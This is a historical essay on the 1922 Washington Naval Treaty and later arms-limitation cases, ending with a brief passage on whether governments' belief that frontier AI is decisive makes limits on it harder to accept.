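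British policy also suggests that the difficulty was real. Papers Past's *Limiting War Weapons*, a report of early December, explained that much of the British objection to submarines also applied to bombing aeroplanes and poison gas. But commercial aeroplanes and ordinary chemicals could be used in war, while submarines had no peaceful commercial use. Britain therefore proposed to abolish only the submarine. Leaving aircraft unlimited did not require a belief in air power, since the American officers who still called the battleship the backbone of the fleet had no better way of counting aeroplanes than Mitchell did.

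Sir John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, thought the gap was a serious fault. In his official report, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922), he called the aeroplane a growing danger to warships that made the future of the remaining fleets uncertain. He wrote that the treaty restricted the battleship's development but left its "most formidable enemy" free to grow. The Admiralty had used the same argument against the building holiday.

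The powers agreed not to rebuild their old capital ships, but allowed each navy to add up to 3,000 tons of anti-torpedo bulges and deck armour to a ship. This exception suggests that governments were unsure whether bombs and torpedoes would defeat capital ships. The conference also set up a commission to consider new weapons and the laws of war. Its jurists drafted rules for air warfare at The Hague in the winter of 1922–23, but no treaty followed.

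### Aircraft carriers

Difficulty in counting carriers cannot explain the treaty's generous terms for them. Carriers took years to build in yards that foreign attachés could watch, and they had no commercial use. The treaty defined a carrier as a warship of more than 10,000 tons designed only to carry aircraft. It could not normally exceed 27,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches. These limits would stop a navy from building a battleship and calling it a carrier.

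Britain and the United States were each allowed exactly enough carrier tonnage for five ships of the largest normal size, and Japan was allowed enough for three. No navy was close to its limit. The United States commissioned its first carrier, a converted coal ship, in March 1922. Britain had the most experience and several carriers in service or under construction, all but one of them conversions. Japan was building the *Hōshō*, which was too small to count as a carrier under the treaty. The naval critic whose article appears on Teaching American History pointed out that the agreement specifically provided for carrier forces to expand.

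The treaty also treated every carrier that existed or was under construction on 12 November 1921 as experimental, so a navy could replace it at any age within its total carrier tonnage. Without this clause, navies would have had to keep their carriers for twenty years, as they did their battleships. Governments did not yet know what made a good carrier, and the clause let a navy scrap a poor design from 1918 and build another, although it had to keep an unsatisfactory battleship until the 1930s.

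Money was also a factor. Each power could build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons and could use hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The Americans turned two unfinished battle cruisers into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, saving part of what they had already spent on the ships. Japan planned to convert two battle cruisers, but an earthquake wrecked one in 1923 and the battleship *Kaga* replaced it.

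Of the weapons discussed at Washington, the carrier best fits the idea that governments protect what they expect to need. But they could protect it without expecting it to replace the battleship. A high limit suited the General Board, which wanted carriers as long as they did not delay battleships. It also did not require any country to destroy a carrier or give up one it had planned.

### The submarine

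Britain had wanted to abolish the submarine since the war. According to the Naval Submarine League, an American association, it favoured a total ban at the 1919 Paris peace conference, while American planners defended the submarine as a legitimate weapon but would have accepted a ban that applied to every country.

Hughes's first plan at Washington would have allowed submarine fleets to grow. Lord Lee, First Lord of the Admiralty since 1921, calculated that Britain could build another 9,500 tons, the United States 6,500 and Japan 21,800. According to a report in Papers Past, he found it strange that a conference on limiting armaments would propose increasing a type of ship that Britain thought more objectionable than the battleship. Another cable in the same archive gives the British and American figures as 95,000 and 65,000 tons, which must be a mistake because Britain's whole allowance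 was 90,000.

On 22 December Lee proposed that all the powers abolish submarines, basing his argument on the war against merchant ships. Salmond reports that Britain had needed at least three thousand vessels against an average of nine or ten German boats near its coast. That average leaves out boats in port or on passage, but the disproportion was still huge. It explains both why Britain feared the submarine and why it attracted countries that could not afford a large fleet.

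In a message to Hughes, printed in Papers Past, Briand had already defended his refusal to limit smaller craft, arguing that capital ships were for attack, while light cruisers, torpedo boats and submarines were for defence. Albert Sarraut, who spoke for France after Briand went home, said that France needed submarines to protect its troop transports and sea routes in wartime. France had the second-largest overseas empire, and its navy had just accepted the same share of battleships as Italy's. Engvig, in *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic*, writes that the conference's outcome humiliated France.

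Italy and Japan also said they needed submarines for defence. In November Katō had suggested that Japan might want to come close to the largest navies in a "type of vessel of strictly defensive character", according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan*. The critic in Teaching American History believed that Japan was building submarines able to cross the Pacific, spend a month off the American coast and return without refuelling. If so, they would not have been strictly defensive. The American advisory committee also wanted to keep the submarine as a legitimate warship. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* (1927) is therefore right that blaming France alone for the failure of abolition is unfair.

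Hughes then proposed reducing submarines to 60,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, according to figures Amery later gave in Hansard's *Great Powers Submarine Tonnage*. The other three powers would have kept roughly what they had, which for France was a little over 31,000 tons. On 28 December France instead claimed 90,000 tons of submarines and 330,000 tons of other small warships, according to Papers Past. The second figure was more than Hughes had proposed for Japan.

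Arthur Balfour told the committee that a submarine fleet so large in proportion to France's battleships could only be meant for sinking merchant ships. Carlo Schanzer, for Italy, said that the French decision gravely concerned his country. According to The Spectator (1922), Sarraut answered that the other powers had fixed France's tonnage without regard to its needs. Hughes closed the discussion as hopeless, but remarked that nobody had yet answered the British arguments.

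Lee tried again on 30 December, this time with evidence of French intentions. He read out passages from Captain Raoul Castex's articles in the *Revue Maritime*, which the French naval staff published, and presented them as a defence of German submarine warfare. Some of the worst lines were Castex's summary of German doctrine rather than his own opinion. The *Spectator* conceded Lee's mistake, but its writer had read the articles and found that Castex, while not advocating atrocities, did think the German view mainly justified. When Sueter asked about the quotation in the Commons, Balfour said he rather regretted that Castex's articles could not now fall into oblivion (Hansard, 1922).

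The admirals did not agree that the submarine was a decisive weapon. A newspaper account of June 1922 in Papers Past gives three opinions. Lord Wemyss, the former First Sea Lord, thought submarines were almost useless against commerce if their crews obeyed the law. Balfour thought commerce was the only thing they had ever attacked successfully. Sims expected submarines and aircraft to be the most important weapons of future naval war, against both fleets and merchant ships. France's position did not depend on Sims being right. A submarine fleet of 90,000 tons weighed less than three battleships of the maximum size, and it would force Britain to spend heavily on escorts even if it could never defeat the Royal Navy.

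The submarine therefore escaped a limit mainly because weaker navies valued it. Britain feared it more than any other weapon and tried hardest to ban it, but a ban needed the consent of every navy. Abolition would have deprived France of its cheapest means of threatening a stronger fleet, while Britain would have lost about 80,000 tons of submarines and kept 22 capital ships. Capital-ship cuts were easier to share out because Hughes could take ships from all three of the largest navies in rough proportion to their strength.

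Lloyd George understood the difficulty, so in November he had been willing to let France and Italy have more battleships in exchange. A limit on the size of submarines, which would have made them less useful far from home, might also have eased some British fears. The naval historian Joseph Moretz notes that Britain would have liked such a limit but did not get that either.

### Rules that never came into force

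Elihu Root, one of the American delegates, proposed a way to condemn the German campaign without giving up the submarine. Papers Past's *Submarine Limits* reported that the committee adopted his first two resolutions on 6 January 1922. Under his rules, a submarine had to order a merchant ship to stop for a search before seizing it, and could not sink it until the crew and passengers were safe. Anyone who broke the rules, even on a superior's orders, could be tried as if for piracy. The five powers also agreed among themselves not to use submarines against commerce at all.

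A submarine had no room for the crew of a ship it sank and was vulnerable on the surface, so these rules would have taken away most of its value as a raider. British delegates had more reason to welcome the rules than to trust them. Only a month earlier, *Limiting War Weapons* had argued that human nature made a ban on submarine attacks against merchant ships impossible to enforce. Britain accepted the rules anyway because the proposal to abolish submarines had failed.

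The powers put the rules into a separate treaty on submarines and poison gas. All five had to ratify it, and France never did, so it never came into force. At the London conference of 1930 the five powers agreed on a simpler version, without the piracy clause or the ban on attacking commerce. Papers Past's *Submarine Warfare* shows that the delegates presented these rules as established international law, which made them easier to accept because no country appeared to be giving anything up.

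### Cruisers without a number

The dispute over submarines also decided what happened to cruisers. Balfour had told the second public session in November that an empire with long trade routes needed cruisers that had nothing to do with the battle fleet. *Naval Limitation* (1921), in New Zealand's Evening Post, reported an American spokesman's remark that tonnage mattered less in smaller ships than in capital ships, and took it as a hint that Hughes would give way.

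Lloyd George was firmer. DesRosiers (1966), in *The Royal Navy, 1922-1930*, quotes his cable to Balfour, which said that there was little chance of abolishing submarines and that, if they remained, Britain must insist on complete freedom to build ships of less than about 10,000 tons, even "at the cost of complete rupture". The French claim of 28 December gave Balfour a good public reason to demand this freedom, but the Cabinet already intended to have it. Britain would probably have resisted a strict cruiser limit in any case, although French resistance did indirectly help the Royal Navy in the conference debates, as the military history site Weapons and Warfare says.

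None of the three reasons for leaving a weapon unlimited fits the cruiser well. Cruisers were a familiar type and easy to count. Weaker navies wanted them, but Britain, which had the most, fought hardest against limiting them. It needed many ships spread over the world to protect its trade, so equality with the United States meant something different in cruisers than in battleships. Gamble counts continued British superiority in cruisers among the gains that Balfour saved from the conference.

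The powers did limit the size of each cruiser, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Most British cruisers of the war had been much smaller, displacing between 3,500 and 5,000 tons and carrying 6-inch guns. By the usual account, the higher figures left room for the *Hawkins* class, a few unusually large British ships with 7.5-inch guns. Once the treaty allowed ships of that size, no large navy wanted to build smaller ones and risk meeting a stronger enemy, so cruisers built to the limit became standard. This reduced the benefit to Britain of having avoided a limit on numbers, because it would have prered many smaller cruisers.

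Britain began its first ships of the new type in 1924, and Parliament quarrelled over the cruiser programme almost every year. The US Congress authorised eight cruisers in 1924 and fifteen more in 1929. By 1930 Japan had built or begun twelve cruisers with 8-inch guns, some of them well below the maximum size. This race was much cheaper than the one in capital ships, but the powers had moved some of their competition into a class whose numbers they had not limited.

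President Coolidge called another conference at Geneva in June 1927, but France and Italy declined to take part. U.S. Naval Institute's *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927) gives the Americans' upper limits as 300,000 tons of cruisers for Britain and 180,000 for Japan, and 250,000 tons of destroyers each for Britain and the United States. Britain said it needed seventy cruisers, a figure based on Jellicoe's advice after a tour of the empire. Within 300,000 tons, they would have averaged less than 4,300 tons each. If fifteen had been of the largest size, the other fifty-five would have averaged about 2,700 tons, too small to be useful on a distant trade route.

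The United States had few overseas bases and wanted large cruisers with long range and 8-inch guns. Britain wanted to restrict these ships and have many smaller cruisers with 6-inch guns. British delegates also tried to reopen the capital-ship rules, but the Americans considered this outside the conference's terms. The talks failed in August.

In *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, Andrade (1966) concludes that disarmament is less likely to succeed when nations have deeper quarrels. The 1927 Geneva conference fits this rule badly, because Britain and the United States had no serious political quarrel at the time. They failed to agree because a ship that suited one navy did not suit the other, and because each could keep building without much immediate danger.

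A settlement came in London in April 1930, after Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government had cut the British requirement to fifty cruisers. The treaty set these limits for the end of 1936:

| Tons allowed | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
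| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The United States was allowed more large cruisers and Britain more small ones, so the two could be roughly equal without building the same fleet. Japan won the equality in submarines that Katō had hinted at in 1921. According to an official American statement on ibiblio, a digital archive, the London treaty extended limits to the whole of the three largest navies. France and Italy accepted only a maximum size for each submarine, so the Naval Submarine League is wrong to name France instead of Japan as the third country that accepted a limit on total submarine tonnage.

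France could therefore still build as many submarines as it liked. Britain again protected its freedom to respond by insisting on a clause that let any of the three largest navies exceed its treaty totals if an outside power's shipbuilding threatened its security.

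## When doubt about a weapon makes a limit cheap

Lloyd George's ministers argued about the battleship's future without putting a figure on their doubts, but a rough calculation shows how much doubt would justify a limit. A limit saves money but leaves the country weaker in one kind of weapon. That weakness does serious harm only if a war comes and the weapon decides it. The government should accept the limit if it believes the chance of such a war is smaller than the saving divided by the loss the country would then suffer.

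### The threshold

Going by the Admiralty's request of August 1920, a limit would have saved £84.5 million. Nobody can say what defeat at sea would have cost Britain, so the loss used here, £400 million or nearly five times the yearly navy budget, is purely illustrative. With these figures, a minister should have accepted the limit if he thought the chance that capital ships would decide a war was below 84.5 divided by 400, or about 21 per cent, and built the ships if he thought it was higher. Beatty would probably have put the loss far higher. At £4,000 million the threshold drops to about 2 per cent, so only a minister who thought such a war almost impossible should have accepted the limit.

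The saving is open to argument too. The table keeps the invented loss of £400 million and changes only the sum saved.

| What Britain avoids paying for | Saving | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The Admiralty's full request of August 1920 | £84.5 million | 21% |
| Eight capital ships, by Navy General Board's estimate | £75 million | 19% |
| The four battle cruisers of 1921, by the government's estimate | At least £30 million | 8% |

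The last figure comes from Austen Chamberlain, who told the Commons in March 1922 that cancelling the four ships would save about £2 million that year and at least £30 million in the end. Hansard (1922) also records his estimate that sending the British delegation cost no more than £50,000. Going without four ships would do less harm than going without eight, so the true threshold in the last row is probably higher than 8 per cent. If the Treasury never meant to pay for the four ships, as Navy General Board maintains, the treaty saved less than Chamberlain claimed, but Britain also gave up less.

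The probability in this sum is the chance that war will come multiplied by the chance that capital ships will decide it. A minister with complete faith in the battleship could still accept the limit if he put the chance of war at 20 per cent, just under the threshold. If he put it at 50 per cent, he would have to believe that battleships had less than a 42 per cent chance of deciding the war. Ministers who believed their own 1919 instruction to expect no great war for ten years had a reason to accept a ten-year limit without doubting the battleship, which is a problem for Gamble's argument that they had lost faith in it.

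The calculation also leaves out Britain's rank among the powers. When Churchill feared that Britain would be a great power only on sufferance, he was thinking of how other governments would treat it in peacetime. If ministers valued that standing at £40 million, subtracting it from the saving would lower the threshold from 21 to 11 per cent. Their private doubts about the battleship would not reduce this loss, because it depended on what Washington and Tokyo believed.

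### What a ratio does to the loss

The £400 million loss assumes that a country stops building while its rivals continue. A ratio limit makes the rivals stop too, because it fixes the parties' relative strength as well as the total. In 1921 Britain had one post-Jutland ship and the United States had twelve under way, but by Gamble's count the treaty left them with three each. According to Hansard, the government's spokesman assured the Commons in March 1922 that it had agreed "without any dereliction from the one-power standard". If the ratio cut the illustrative loss to £100 million, the threshold would rise to about 85 per cent. If the loss fell below £84.5 million, Britain should accept the limit even if it trusted the battleship completely, as Beatty did when he accepted Hughes's numbers.

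The United States was giving up a lead, so a ratio that left it equal with Britain made its position worse. Borah's estimate of $640 million for finishing the capital ships can serve as the saving. Suppose the lead was worth $2,000 million in a war that battleships decided, which is another invented figure. Giving it up then made sense only if the chance of such a war was below 32 per cent. An American who expected a war in the Pacific and believed in the battleship should have refused. The case for a limit therefore needed doubt about the battleship more in Washington than elsewhere, but the president's naval advisers had the least doubt. Harding and Hughes must have relied on something else, most likely a low estimate of the danger of war and their judgement of how much tax voters would accept.

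The American decision to scrap unfinished ships became harder each month as work on them continued. Cancelling a $40 million ship saves $40 million on the day work starts, $20 million when she is half finished and only $8 million when she is 80 per cent finished, although the navy loses the same ship each time. If going without a ship that proves useful would lose the navy $100 million, cancelling her is worthwhile only when the chance that she proves useful is below 40 per cent at the start, 20 per cent at the halfway point and 8 per cent when she is 80 per cent finished. John Maurer, in his chapter in the Goldstein and Maurer volume, estimates that after another year of work five American battleships and two battle cruisers would have been more than half complete. He concludes that the conference met while scrapping them was still politically bearable.

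### Ten years to find out

A government that is unsure can also put off the decision. A navy that buys a battleship and then changes its mind recovers little more than the scrap value. Suppose ministers in 1921 saw a 30 per cent chance that by 1931 new weapons would have shown the capital ship to be obsolete. If they spent £84.5 million at once, they could expect to waste about £25 million on average. If they waited until 1931, they could build only if the ships still made sense. Richmond had also advised Bonar Law's committee to wait, though without these figures.

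Beatty estimated that waiting would cost £20 million more than gradual replacement, plus £20 million in unemployment pay. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of learning that the battleship is obsolete is above 24 per cent on the first figure alone, or above 47 per cent on both. These percentages are rough, because Beatty was costing a larger schedule of replacements than the eight ships. They still show why ministers' doubts mattered more to the length of the holiday than to the ratio. A minister who put the chance at one in ten should have sided with Beatty, while one who put it at one in two should have sided with Lloyd George.

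Interest gave the Treasury a reason to delay building, whatever the Chancellor thought of the battleship. The government was paying 5 per cent on its war loan, and at that rate £52 million set aside in 1921 would grow to £84.5 million by 1931. Putting off the whole programme for ten years was therefore worth about £33 million. The gain over the slow, steady building that Beatty wanted was smaller, because his plan also left much of the spending until later.

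If one country waits alone, its rivals may build more ships in the meantime. The building holiday removed most of that risk, but ministers also needed the evidence to arrive within ten years, and it did not. The powers extended the holiday for most ships in 1930, and a British inquiry of 1936 still reported that the case against the capital ship "has yet to be tested", according to *The Capital Ship* (1936), an article in New Zealand's Evening Post. The committee found that bombing trials on real ships were generally too expensive. Peacetime experiments could show how deeply a bomb penetrated armour, but not how airmen would aim under fire.

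### Whether a doubted weapon needs a treaty

Doubt about the battleship makes a treaty easier to accept only up to a point, because ministers who were certain that battleships were useless could stop building alone and let their rivals waste money. In the illustrative figures, a British minister who put the chance that capital ships would decide a war below 21 per cent would stop building whatever other countries did. One who put it above 85 per cent would keep building even if they stopped. The treaty changes the decision only for a minister whose estimate falls between the two.

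The case for navies giving up capital ships together appears in a 1926 U.S. Naval Institute article defending the battleship. Its writer granted that if every navy gave them up, relative strength would stay the same, provided the treaty ratios applied to other warships, which they did not. If one country gave them up and another kept them, the balance of power would become uncertain. Britain's conduct fits a middle level of doubt about the battleship. It stopped building unilaterally in 1919, when the newest foreign ships were years from completion, but ordered four battle cruisers in 1921, when those ships were closer to completion.

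Some writers believe that the treaty made little difference. Maurer reports Bruce Berkowitz's argument in *Calculated Risks* (1987) that domestic politics would have ruled out heavy spending on battleships anyway. The strategist Colin Gray argues more generally in *House of Cards* (1992) that the more eager countries are to fight one another, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons, so agreements follow good relations and do not create them. Bauer, in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, summarizes Gray's paradox as the claim that arms control is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible, though she thinks it remains useful. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, similarly argues that hostile governments arm according to their political aims and treat negotiations as a way to gain an advantage.

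Gray's paradox fits the threshold sum fairly well, because when war is unlikely, states give up little by accepting a limit, whatever anyone thinks of the weapon. But a treaty that isn't needed to prevent a war may still be needed to stop the spending. Britain and the United States were unlikely to fight in the 1920s, yet both were preparing to build. Maurer quotes Harding telling a journalist a month before the conference that "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it." Henry Cabot Lodge, a senator on the American delegation, did not believe that Britain or Japan would accept the offer. Although they were friendly, Britain and the United States had already failed to settle the matter at Paris in 1919 and through a special British ambassador later that year. Harding may have been bluffing, and Congress might have refused him the money, but Berkowitz has to assume that Congress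 would have refused.

The relationship between Japan and the United States supports Gray better. The limits lasted while Japanese governments wanted to cooperate, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. The two countries were at war five years after Japan's treaty obligations ended. Maurer largely concedes the point when he writes that arms control cannot exist "in a political vacuum". The treaty did at least slow breakout, which means leaving a limit, or cheating on it, to gain a lead before others can respond. Japan laid down the giant battleship *Yamato* in November 1937 and put it into service in December 1941, seven years after the notice. By then the United States had finished two new battleships and had eight more under construction.

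### Balloons at The Hague

At the first Hague Peace Conference, in 1899, Russia proposed limits on armies, navies, guns and explosives. The great powers turned down nearly all of these but agreed, without debate in full session, to ban the dropping of explosives from balloons. Royse, in *Aerial Bombardment* (1928), a study of attempts to regulate bombing, argues that they agreed because the weapon was useless. Free balloons drifted with the wind, and when the Austrians sent small ones carrying bombs over Venice in 1849, some blew back over their own lines. Captain William Crozier, the American military delegate, explained that the conference had protected the "efficacy" of weapons and restricted only methods that armies did not need.

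Crozier thought that inventors might soon produce a balloon worth using, so he asked for a five-year ban instead of the permanent one Russia wanted. His caution was reasonable, since Count Zeppelin was building his first airship and the US government had granted Samuel Langley $50,000 to develop a flying machine that could carry a man. The French delegate, General Mounier, also expected better balloons to become a practical and lawful weapon. The text printed by the International Committee of the Red Cross contains the five-year term and binds the parties only in wars among themselves. Royse suspects that Russia, whose own airship projects had failed, wanted to hold back countries that were doing better. His evidence is circumstantial, but if he is right, one government supported the ban because it believed in the weapon.

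The second conference renewed the ban in 1907, to last until a third conference that never met. According to a historical note in *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, progress in flying had made the great powers more reserved. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia either did not sign or did not ratify, and Britain and the United States were the only great powers that did both. In November 1911 an Italian airman dropped small bombs on Turkish forces in Libya. The powers gave up nothing by accepting the ban while aircraft could not bomb, and most of them abandoned it once aircraft might.

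Delegates in 1899 doubted whether a new weapon had arrived, while Lloyd George doubted whether an old one would last. As a new weapon improves, states give up more by limiting it, so a short ban expires just when it would begin to matter. If an old weapon really is in decline, states give up less each year by limiting it.

Royse claimed that no country in modern times had voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. The American sacrifice of 1922 is a harder test of this claim than the balloon ban, because the US Navy had no doubt that its new battleships were effective. Royse could answer that parity with Britain was not a disadvantage, but the United States had been on course for a clear lead. His rule describes the British position better. In an introduction to the book, Captain J. O. Fisher of the US Navy recalls that the admiral Earl St Vincent attacked the prime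 minister, William Pitt, for encouraging an early submarine inventor in 1804–05. St Vincent said that Britain commanded the seas and did not want a kind of warfare that could end that command. British delegates asked for the abolition of submarines in 1921 for much the same reason, because submarines had proved effective.

### Missile defence and multiple warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to destroy incoming nuclear warheads. Each country could have two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles but left both sides free to put several warheads on each missile and aim them at different targets.

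Many American scientists thought that missile defence would fail, because an attacker could add decoys or extra warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. In August 1969 the US Senate split evenly over an amendment to stop the American system. The American and Soviet governments also feared defences that worked. A country that felt protected might be more willing to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. Doubt and fear were both reasons to accept a limit, so it is impossible to say how much of the agreement came from doubt alone.

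In 1974 the two governments reduced the allowance to one site each. The Americans finished theirs in North Dakota the following year, and the House of Representatives voted almost immediately to close it. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The American closure shows that a country can give up a weapon it considers nearly useless without a treaty requiring it to. But Congress might have hesitated if the Soviet Union had been free to build defences across the whole country. The treaty had no end date, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002 because it wanted a defence against smaller missile forces such as North Korea's.

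Hardly anyone doubted that missiles with multiple warheads would work. The United States deployed them in 1970, about three years before the Soviet Union first tested its own, and Soviet leaders did not want a ban that would fix them in second place. Satellites could count launchers but not the warheads on each missile. In 1970 each side proposed a ban on terms the other was sure to refuse. The Americans demanded inspections on Soviet territory, and the Soviet plan would have stopped deployment but allowed the tests Moscow still needed.

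In his foreword to the Goldstein and Maurer volume, Ernest May recalls that the Oxford scholar Hedley Bull used the naval treaties as a warning to nuclear negotiators. Bull argued that limits on big-gun ships had encouraged work on carriers and submarines, and that limits on one class of nuclear weapon might have a similar effect. Something like this did happen with warheads after the 1972 limit on launchers, although the limit did not start the American programme, which was already well under way.

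### The cases compared

The ratings of doubt in this table are judgements about the people who made the decisions or advised them.

| Case | Strength of doubt | Who held it | Other pressures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Very strong | Most military delegates | Humanitarian feeling | Five-year ban |
| Bombing from the air, 1907 | Fading | Fewer governments | Progress in flying | Renewed, but most great powers stayed out |
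| Capital ships, Britain, 1922 | Moderate | Lloyd George and some ministers | Budget, American building | Ratio and ten-year holiday |
| Capital ships, United States, 1922 | Weak | Army airmen, some senators and retired admirals | Taxes, wish to end the race | Ratio, and 13 of 15 new ships given up |
| Capital ships, Japan, 1922 | Very weak | Hardly anyone in power | Cost, American industry, Pacific bases | Accepted 60 per cent |
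| Aircraft, 1922 | Strong for the present, weak for the future | Most admirals | Civil aviation, no way to count | No limit |
| Aircraft carriers, 1922 | Moderate | Most admirals | Half-built hulls, wish to experiment | High ceiling |
| Submarines, 1922 | Mixed | Wemyss and some other officers | Weaker navies wanted them | No limit on numbers |
| Cruisers, 1922 | None | Nobody | British trade routes | Limit on size only |
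| Missile defence, 1972 | Strong | Scientists, many senators | Cost, fear that it might work | Two sites each |
| Multiple warheads, 1972 | Very weak | Hardly anyone in power | American lead, no way to count | No limit |
| Capital ships, Britain, 1936 | Strong outside the navy | Airmen, some members of Parliament | Japan's departure, rearmament | Building resumed |

Japan accepted a limit on battleships although its leaders still believed in them. Governments left aircraft unlimited although most admirals thought aircraft could not yet threaten a fleet in mid-ocean. In 1936 more people doubted the battleship than in 1922, but Britain still built battleships because a ratio no longer restrained Japan. Strong doubt about a weapon was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a limit. But governments did agree in the only two cases, the balloon and missile defence, where leaders strongly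 doubted a weapon they could count and their rivals would stop too. In both cases, the ban or ceiling took away little that anyone was using.

### Battleships after 1936

The British inquiry of 1936 followed complaints in Parliament. In April, according to Hansard (1936), Lieutenant-Commander Fletcher asked for an independent committee to decide whether the navy still needed capital ships before it spent about £8 million on each new one. Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for coordinating defence, refused and chaired a committee of ministers instead. Its two expert advisers were the head of the air force and the head of the navy, Chatfield, who had been the Admiralty's chief witness on aircraft in 1921.

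Inskip's committee accepted that a large air force could destroy or cripple the strongest battleship in favourable conditions. It still recommended building, and its reasoning followed the threshold sum. Britain would have "wasted money" if it built battleships and the airmen proved right, but it would have "lost the Empire" if it stopped while other powers went on and the airmen proved wrong. The five battleships that Britain began in 1937 would have cost £40 million at Fletcher's price. Against the illustrative loss of £400 million, that gives a threshold of only 10 per cent. Even a minister who was 85 per cent sure that the battleship was obsolete should have built them if he put the chance of war above two in three.

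This reasoning was flawed because money spent on battleships was not available for carriers and aircraft. If the airmen were right, Britain stood to lose more than the price of the ships. The committee ruled out comparing costs because Britain must have capital ships if they were essential, but whether they were essential was the question it was meant to answer. It did quote expert evidence that one battleship cost as much as 43 medium bombers, far fewer than the 1,000 that Mitchell had claimed. The Spectator's *Bomb and Battleship* (1936) called the report "somewhat inconclusive and disturbing". Bombing experiments were still going on in May 1938, when Inskip answered another question about them in Parliament (Hansard, 1938).

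By 1944 the United States had completed ten new battleships. Germany, Italy, France and Japan built them too, so no major navy treated the type as obsolete. Evidence for the doubts came during the war. In October 1939 a German submarine entered Scapa Flow and sank the battleship *Royal Oak* at anchor. Percy Scott had said in 1914 that a submarine could do this. On the night of 11 November 1940, 21 British biplanes from the carrier *Illustrious* attacked the Italian fleet in harbour at Taranto. Eleven carried torpedoes, and five hits disabled three of Italy's six battleships for the loss of two aircraft. Two of the three were back in service by the summer of 1941. Inskip's committee had warned that fleets in harbour needed better protection from air attack.

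On 10 December 1941 more than 80 Japanese naval aircraft from bases in Indochina sank the battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battle cruiser *Repulse* in the open sea off Malaya. The ships had no fighter cover. About 840 British sailors died, and the Japanese lost only a few planes. The *Prince of Wales* was one of the five ships begun in 1937. An early torpedo hit near her propeller shafts, where no bulge could protect her, let in water and cut the power to many of her guns. Three days earlier, a Japanese bomb had blown up the American battleship *Arizona* at Pearl Harbor. The General Board had been right in 1925 that bombs had to pierce the deck or explode alongside, but wrong to think that they would seldom do so.

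The 1926 article defending the battleship argued that, to end its primacy, aircraft would need ten times their existing radius and load, and bombing would have to be as accurate as gunnery. The writer put the load of a carrier aircraft at about 500 pounds. The torpedoes used at Taranto weighed about 1,600 pounds, so about a threefold increase in load was enough. He also thought torpedo planes would be easy targets because they had to fly low. The Admiralty hoped so too, but they did not prove easy targets for the Italian gunners at Taranto or the British gunners off Malaya.

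Battleships were still dangerous to one another. In May 1941 the German battleship *Bismarck* blew up HMS *Hood*, the ship on which Beatty had based his standard. A torpedo from a carrier aircraft then jammed the *Bismarck*'s rudder, and two British battleships wrecked her with gunfire. One was the *Rodney*, which Balfour had won at Washington in exchange for the *Mutsu*.

The doubters of 1921 were about twenty years early. An Admiralty battle cruiser of that year, finished around 1925, would have served for some fifteen years before aircraft put a battleship out of action in war, and the admirals were right about that period. The historian Corelli Barnett, whose argument Maurer disputes, believes Britain would have been safer if the conference had failed and Britain had kept its Japanese alliance and built more ships. Extra capital ships would have helped against Germany and Italy in 1940.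 Off Malaya, though, they would have needed the fighter cover that the *Prince of Wales* lacked.

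## Frontier AI: does a technology seen as decisive resist limits?

When British ministers agreed to limit battleships in 1922, several of them wondered whether the battleship had a future. Few of the people in charge of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, have similar doubts about it. Presidents, company heads and researchers talk about AI as a technology that will decide which countries and firms come out ahead. By the threshold reasoning that fit the British case, this belief ought to make a limit very hard to accept. Some of the same people also fear losing control of what they build, which is a reason to want a limit.

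### What governments and companies expect

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, declared that the United States was in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. It predicted that the country with the largest collection of AI companies, computers and users would set the world's technical standards and gain the most economically and militarily. When company heads called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Donald Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

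Chinese policy papers put more weight on use. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. If the government expected the first very powerful model to decide everything, it would probably care less about how many factories used ordinary ones. But published plans are an imperfect guide to what a government thinks. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by the American government's broadcaster VOA, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council think tank says the Chinese army has sought AI that would let it decide and act faster than an enemy.

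Company heads make the largest claims. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his view that China is second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it. According to Ojha's summary in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Amodei expected in a later essay that AI would become a source of economic, military, scientific and diplomatic power, and he wanted democracies to coordinate their AI development and their control of chips.

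The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took the belief furthest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a state close to unmatched AI would threaten every other state, whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. Rivals would therefore sabotage its projects, at first by cyberattack and perhaps eventually by striking its data centres. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Before 1914, Lord Fisher had similarly proposed destroying the German fleet in harbour, but nobody in government acted on the idea.

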